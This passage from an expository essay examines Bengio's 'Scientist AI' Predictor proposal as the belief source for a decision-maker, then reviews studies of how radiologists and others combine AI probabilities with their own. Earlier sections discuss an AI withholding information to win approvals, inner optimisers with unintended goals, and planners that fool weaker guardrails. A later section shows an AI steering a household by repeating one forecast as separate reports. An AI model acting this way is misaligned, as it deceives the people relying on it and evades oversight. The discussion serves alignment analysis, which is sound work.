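The last approach makes it clearest that whoever picks between 0.9 and 0.1 is deciding whether the street gets its barrier. In a composite, that choice should depend on the residents' utilities. Either way, the Predictor has to predict what would happen if it gave an answer that it may never give. Fornasiere and colleagues call evaluating such questions accurately an open problem.

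### Hidden knowledge and accidental goals

A network may contain information that its answers don't reflect. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu named the task of extracting this information "eliciting latent knowledge". Someone who asks an ordinary language model whether a house is safe may learn only what a person would say, even if the model has detected signs of damp that a person would miss.

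Bengio and colleagues think their design solves part of this problem. Because the training data separate facts from claims, a user can ask whether the house is safe instead of what a surveyor would write. The Explainer has to put its reasons into words, and the Predictor's probabilities for those reasons feed into its answer, so an explanation that doesn't support the conclusion tends to raise the loss. But they concede that a network could contain beliefs it can't express as statements. Bengio says in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that such a system might withhold knowledge but wouldn't lie.

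In the example of the 1,000 projects, withholding information was enough to make the human lose everything, but that AI chose what to withhold in order to get approvals. Gaps that serve no purpose make forecasts less sharp but don't push the decision in any particular direction. Bengio's claim is therefore less reassuring if the network has acquired a purpose of its own.

Training might accidentally produce a network that contains an inner optimiser, a process that pursues a goal the training loss never specified. Bengio and colleagues reply that the network's errors, whatever their source, would have to form a coordinated pattern to cause serious harm, and that such patterns are rare at every level of loss. Training also would not reward the network for manipulating its future data, because the dataset is fixed.

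This reply is weaker than the ones about feedback. A single inner goal could coordinate thousands of errors, just as the mistaken belief about flattery could, so the number of errors is little evidence of how rare such a network is. C_bad is meant to cover the possibility that training favours these networks by accident. Whether training favours them may depend on whether the planning that helps a network predict clever people also makes it easy to acquire goals, which the theorem doesn't address.

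### Outside criticism and progress

*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a LessWrong post about the 2025 proposal, warns that a system asked how to cure cancer might recommend building an agent to do it. It also argues that training on human writing would bring back the imitation that Bengio wants to avoid. Bengio's answer to the second point is contextualization, which hasn't yet been tested at the scale of a modern language model.

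The post's most important objection for a composite is that learning what causes what from correlations requires either taking actions or making causal assumptions. A composite that relied on a predictor that had learned only from correlations might treat insurance cover as a cause of floods. One commenter replies that some causal assumptions are readily available, such as that causes generally precede effects and that people usually describe causes correctly. The dataset can also include the results of experiments people have run, so the Predictor doesn't have to run its own. These results help more with medical treatments than with one household's drains, because nobody has run a trial on those drains.

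Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, reports that critics also argue the approach would be less technically solid in practice and may arrive too late to matter because other AI systems are advancing so quickly. Bengio replies that he can reuse most of the methods behind current models. But he and his colleagues don't want to start from an existing language model, because it would already have learned to imitate people. In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues described the work as under way, with much still to do. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the core components at scale.

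### What a composite would gain

If the design works, the AI supplying a composite's beliefs will have no stake in what the composite does. The household wouldn't have to find out what commission the AI earns or set one forecaster against another. It could also ask about outcomes in its own words, such as whether the house will still be sound in ten years. If "sound" could mean several things, the Predictor is supposed to account for that ambiguity in its probability instead of choosing one meaning.

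The safety argument doesn't cover honest mistakes, and a composite can make them worse by searching for the act that looks best. Suppose it compares 1,000 flood plans that are all worth 0, but the Predictor's errors give each an estimated value chosen at random between −10 and +10. The plan it picks will appear to be worth almost +10. Bengio described a version of this problem to 80,000 Hours, in which an AI that plans actions is much smarter than the guardrail that checks them and may find actions that the guardrail wrongly approves. He would have the Predictor estimate how reliable its answers are and refuse questions on which it does badly. He also hopes to use the Predictor to build an agent with similar safety guarantees, but the 2026 argument doesn't cover agents.

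The argument also doesn't cover people who use an honest Predictor to do harm. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that a public version could refuse questions about how agents would behave, such as what an expert chemist would do to make a drug. Applied strictly, this rule would also stop the household from asking whether its insurer is likely to pay.

The Predictor doesn't supply the household's utilities. It could estimate them from what people say and do, but purchases alone don't separate the household's values from its beliefs, so an honest Predictor would have to remain uncertain about both unless it had other evidence. People also have to define the harmful event. Bengio and colleagues remark that a definition able to withstand determined optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They think a rougher one is enough for a guardrail, provided that giving no answer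 is safe, which it may not be when a storm is coming and someone has to decide about the sluice gate.

The scaffold also chooses the questions, so an insurer that ran it could get selective reports from an honest Predictor. The insurer could list houses on both low and high ground and ask only how likely a house on the list is to flood. With the same mix of houses as in the earlier commission example, the Predictor would correctly answer 0.3, and the owners on high ground would again buy insurance they don't need. Bengio and colleagues require explicit, audited criteria for every choice made outside the Predictor. The audit should cover the choice of questions, because an auditor who checked only the answers would find them well calibrated.

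## What people do when a machine gives them probabilities

Even if an auditor approves every question and answer, the household may not follow the composite rule. The rule assumes that the household replaces its own probability with the AI's, and that seeing the forecast doesn't change the household's utilities. Either assumption can fail when people make the final decision themselves, as doctors and officials usually do. Researchers have tested the first assumption much more thoroughly than the second.

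### Radiologists with an AI's probabilities

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. (This is not the team of Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, who modelled prediction and judgment.) Each radiologist used a slider to report the probability of each condition. Unless she had ruled the condition out, she also said whether she would recommend treatment or follow-up. This gave the researchers a record of her beliefs separate from her decisions, which they could not have got from her choices alone.

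The radiologists always saw the X-ray. The researchers varied whether they also saw the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. Most of the radiologists (159) assessed each patient only once. Another 33 assessed the same patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between sessions so they would forget their earlier assessments. The remaining 35 assessed each patient first without the AI and then with it. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

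The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 image classifier. It used only the X-ray but was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. Given one patient with a condition and one without, it gave the patient with the condition a higher probability 85 percent of the time. The best combination of its probabilities with a radiologist's own would have raised this to 88 percent.

When the radiologists could see the AI's probabilities, their own moved about 18 percent closer to the AI's, but their accuracy did not improve on average. Without clinical history, the mean distance between their probabilities and the specialists' verdict was 0.226 without the AI and 0.229 with it, a difference well within the margin of error. Clinical history, which the AI lacked, reduced this distance by 4 percent.

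This average combines gains and losses. The AI's predictions improved radiologists' judgments when they put the probability of a condition near zero, and worsened them when the probability was in the middle of the range. They also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but made judgments worse among those who had been confident that the patient was healthy. Most of the radiologists in the study would have agreed with the specialists more often if they had copied the AI's probability, as a composite does.

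### Counting the same evidence twice

A person who combines a forecast with her own opinion has to know how much of the information in the forecast is new to her. Suppose the household puts the probability of a flood at 0.1, then hears a seasonal forecast of a wet winter, which triples the odds. The odds rise from 1:9 to 3:9, a probability of 0.25. At that probability the insurance policy is worth −5, so the household should decline it.

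Now suppose the AI started from the same 0.1, read the same seasonal forecast, and also reports 0.25. The household has learned nothing new. But if it treated the AI's report as independent evidence, it would triple the odds again, to 9 to 9. It would then believe the probability is 0.5, expect +20 from the policy, and buy it.

This mistake is called correlation neglect. To look for it among the radiologists, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how they combined the two sources:

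$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b \, \ln\frac{P(\text{AI's report} \mid \text{ill})}{P(\text{AI's report} \mid \text{healthy})} + d \, \ln\frac{h}{1-h}$$

Here h is the radiologist's probability without the AI and p is her probability with it. A perfect reasoner would have b = d = 1 and would calculate the first ratio given everything she had already seen in the X-ray. In the best-fitting version, b = 0.26, d = 0.88, and the first ratio takes no account of what she had seen. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight and treated its evidence as independent of theirs.

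With these weights, a radiologist's final estimate can be higher than both her first estimate and the AI's. Suppose she gives a condition a probability of 0.4, the AI gives it 0.3, and 15 percent of patients have it. The AI's 0.3 is twice the base rate, so on its own it is evidence of illness. In the model, she moves from 0.4 to about 0.47. If she and the AI had examined unrelated evidence, she should have moved further, to 0.62. But they examined the same X-ray, and the AI may have detected less in it than she did.

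Agarwal and colleagues prove that giving the AI too little weight cannot by itself make a decision worse, because the person still adjusts in the right direction, but too little. Ignoring the overlap between the AI's information and her own can make her adjust in the wrong direction. They estimate that this happened in 22.5 percent of readings, where the AI increased the radiologists' average error by 0.042.

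### How much overlap is too much

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, work out when double counting outweighs the benefit of extra information. In their model, a person and an AI estimate a quantity, such as the depth of water in the cellar, from pieces of evidence that are all equally useful. A share λ of the AI's pieces are ones the person already has. She knows how reliable each source is but treats them as independent. If τ_H and τ_A measure how much evidence each has, and τ_0 how much she knew at the start, her average squared error is

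$$\frac{1}{T}\left(1 + \frac{2\lambda\tau_A}{T}\right)$$

where T is the sum of τ_H, τ_A and τ_0. If the two sources really were independent, the error would be 1/T, and the bracket shows how much the overlap increases it.

Suppose she has 100 pieces of evidence, which reduce her error from 1 to 0.5, and already has 60 percent of whatever the AI has. This gives:

| AI's pieces of evidence | Person alone | AI alone | Person who double-counts | Perfect combination |
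|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.504 | 0.492 |
| 100 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.467 | 0.444 |
| 150 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.433 | 0.397 |

A weak AI makes her estimate slightly worse, although she could have learned something from it. The AI helps her if it has more than 40 pieces of evidence. If it has more than about 121, she would do better to adopt its estimate unchanged, as a composite does. Amin and colleagues show that even a weak AI helps if less than half of its evidence overlaps with hers. They also show that if AIs improve and people don't learn to use them better, the AI's estimate alone eventually becomes more accurate than the estimates people make with its help.

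The 2019 classifier in the radiology results is a poor guide to how accurate current systems are. A newer one might also use the clinical history, which would improve its estimate, but more of its information would then overlap with what the radiologist already knows.

Language models' errors may overlap a good deal with people's. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) compared predictions by people and language models on forecasting and social science questions, and found that the two groups' errors were positively correlated. Telling the models to focus on factors others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not reliably remove it.

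Shared errors are a problem even for someone who reasons perfectly, if she doesn't know how good the AI is. Byun and Wilder model a person who wants a rule for using the AI that is never worse than ignoring it, and sometimes better, however good the AI turns out to be within the limits she considers possible. For estimates scored by squared error, such a rule exists if and only if

$$\gamma < \delta \, \frac{\text{Var}(\phi_H \mid \theta)}{\text{Var}(\phi_H)}$$

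where δ is the lowest covariance she thinks possible between the AI's signal and the truth θ, γ is the highest possible covariance between its errors and hers, and φ_H is her own signal. The fraction is the share of variation in her signal that is error. If it is a half, γ must be less than half of δ. If she is more expert and it is a tenth, γ must be less than a tenth of δ. An expert therefore has less room to tolerate errors that she shares with the AI.

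Some people ignore uncertain predictions. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers disregarded scores in the middle of the range and paid attention to extreme ones. The radiologists might have done better if they had also ignored mid-range predictions, since the AI harmed their readings there.

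Agarwal and colleagues recommend deciding in advance who handles each case. They calculate that the AI should decide some cases alone and radiologists should decide most of the others without seeing its probabilities. For cloudy patches in the lungs, a radiologist should be involved in at most 51 percent of cases, however serious a missed diagnosis is. If radiologists combined evidence correctly, many more cases should go to a radiologist who sees the AI's probabilities.

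### Repetition as a way to persuade

Someone who wants to steer a decision can exploit double counting. Amin and colleagues cite a 2022 paper in which Gilat Levy, Inés Moreno de Barreda and Ronny Razin show that a persuader can fully manipulate people who treat correlated information as independent.

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's theory, a judge's beliefs after the investigation must average to her belief before it, which limits how many convictions the prosecutor can get. This limit no longer holds if she counts evidence twice. Suppose the AI passes on each wet forecast to the household in three reports that seem to come from separate sources. The household triples the odds of a flood once for each report, raising its probability from 0.1 to 0.75. Given the forecast's record in the earlier example, wet forecasts come in 24 percent of years. The household's belief therefore averages at least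 0.24 × 0.75 = 0.18, although the chance of a flood is 0.1. All three reports are true, so checking them one at a time would not reveal that they repeat the same forecast.

A composite avoids this mistake because it takes one probability from the AI and doesn't combine it with anything. The household could still make the mistake if it can overrule the composite.

### Whether values stay the same

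The radiology experiment also gives some idea of the values a human would supply to a composite. Agarwal and colleagues used the probability at which each radiologist began to recommend follow-up to estimate how she weighed a false alarm against a missed illness. By the median estimate, a false alarm is about half as bad as a miss, so follow-up is worthwhile above a probability of 0.33. The threshold was below 0.21 in a quarter of the estimates and above 0.56 in another quarter. If the AI reports a probability of 0.4, a composite would therefore order follow-up using the median radiologist's values but not those of the most reluctant quarter.

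These estimates assume that seeing the AI's probabilities doesn't change a radiologist's values. The analysis has no term for access to the AI, so it doesn't test this assumption, but the data could be used to test it. If a radiologist recommended follow-up above a reported probability of 0.33 without the AI, but above 0.25 with it, she would have gone from treating a false alarm as half as bad as a miss to treating it as a third as bad.

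Her reported probabilities are probably honest enough for this. The patients were past cases, so she had no stake in whether they were ill, unlike a household forecasting its own flood. The AI's effects were similar whether or not the researchers offered a bonus for accuracy. But missing an illness in a past patient harms nobody, so she might set a different threshold in a clinic.

In an online experiment reported in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) had 2,140 members of the public make simulated versions of two kinds of government decision. Seeing an algorithm's risk assessments led participants to give risk more weight. Green and Chen warn that such shifts could increase racial disparities, and that better predictions don't necessarily lead to better decisions.

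For example, suppose someone has to decide whether to detain a defendant before trial. She counts detention as a loss of 30 and a crime committed on release as a loss of 100, so she detains anyone whose probability of committing one is above 0.3. If seeing the risk score makes her count the crime as 150, her threshold falls to 0.2. She now detains a defendant with a probability of 0.25, although her estimate of his risk has not changed. If 10 percent of one racial group and 20 percent of another have probabilities between 0.2 and 0.3, the gap between their detention rates grows by 10 percentage points.

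Green and Chen object that shifts like this would change public policy without democratic deliberation. Legislators may have intended a particular balance between safety and liberty, and a tool that supplies only probabilities could alter it. Government Technology reported that the study suggests algorithms may change judges' priorities without the judges noticing. But the participants were not judges, whose training or experience might make them more or less susceptible.

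It is also unclear whether a change of this sort is a change in values. The score may draw attention to risk, so that people briefly forget about the defendant's job or family, and they might reject the new weighting if someone pointed it out. From the decision alone, an observer can't rule out a change in belief either, because someone who detains a defendant after seeing a probability of 0.25 may privately think the defendant is more dangerous than that. Asking people for their own probability just before they decide would help to separate these explanations.

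A designer could protect the joint decision-maker by asking the human for her utilities before showing her any probabilities. But the human would then have to work out the payoffs in every state that might matter, instead of only the one the AI identifies.

### The cost of overruling the machine

People may also follow a machine because they don't want to be seen going against it. A doctor who overrules an AI and turns out to be wrong may have to explain herself to a patient's lawyer, whereas following the AI would have given her an excuse. Bryce McLaughlin and Jann Spiess call such preferences recommendation-dependent, because the recommendation becomes a default and departing from it is a drawback in itself.

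Suppose the household feels a penalty of 15 whenever it goes against the AI's recommendation on insurance. If the AI recommends declining, the household buys only when 100p − 30 is more than 15, so its own probability p must be above 0.45. If the AI recommends buying, the household declines only when 100p − 30 is below −15, so p must be below 0.15. When p is between 0.15 and 0.45, the household follows the AI's recommendation. Without the penalty, it would buy whenever p was above 0.3.

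An observer who saw only the purchases might conclude that the household trusted the AI's forecasts, even though the household's beliefs had not changed. If the household declined insurance on the AI's advice, a composite that learned utilities from such choices would make a similar error, underestimating how much the household valued being covered in a flood.

One test is to give two groups the same probability but only one of them a recommendation. If the recommendation follows mechanically from the probability and from utilities that both groups know, it adds no information about floods, so a difference in their choices would be hard to explain as a difference in belief. Withholding the recommendation might also be a remedy, and McLaughlin and Spiess discuss algorithms that do this selectively. But a household that knows its threshold is 0.3 can work out the recommendation from a forecast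 of 0.2.

Whether a composite should count the drawbacks of overruling the AI depends on where they come from. A doctor's fear of a lawsuit matters to her, but it is no reason to give the patient a different treatment. When the patient supplies the utilities and the AI supplies the probabilities, the doctor's fear is left out of the calculation, though it may still affect the decision if she has to approve the result.
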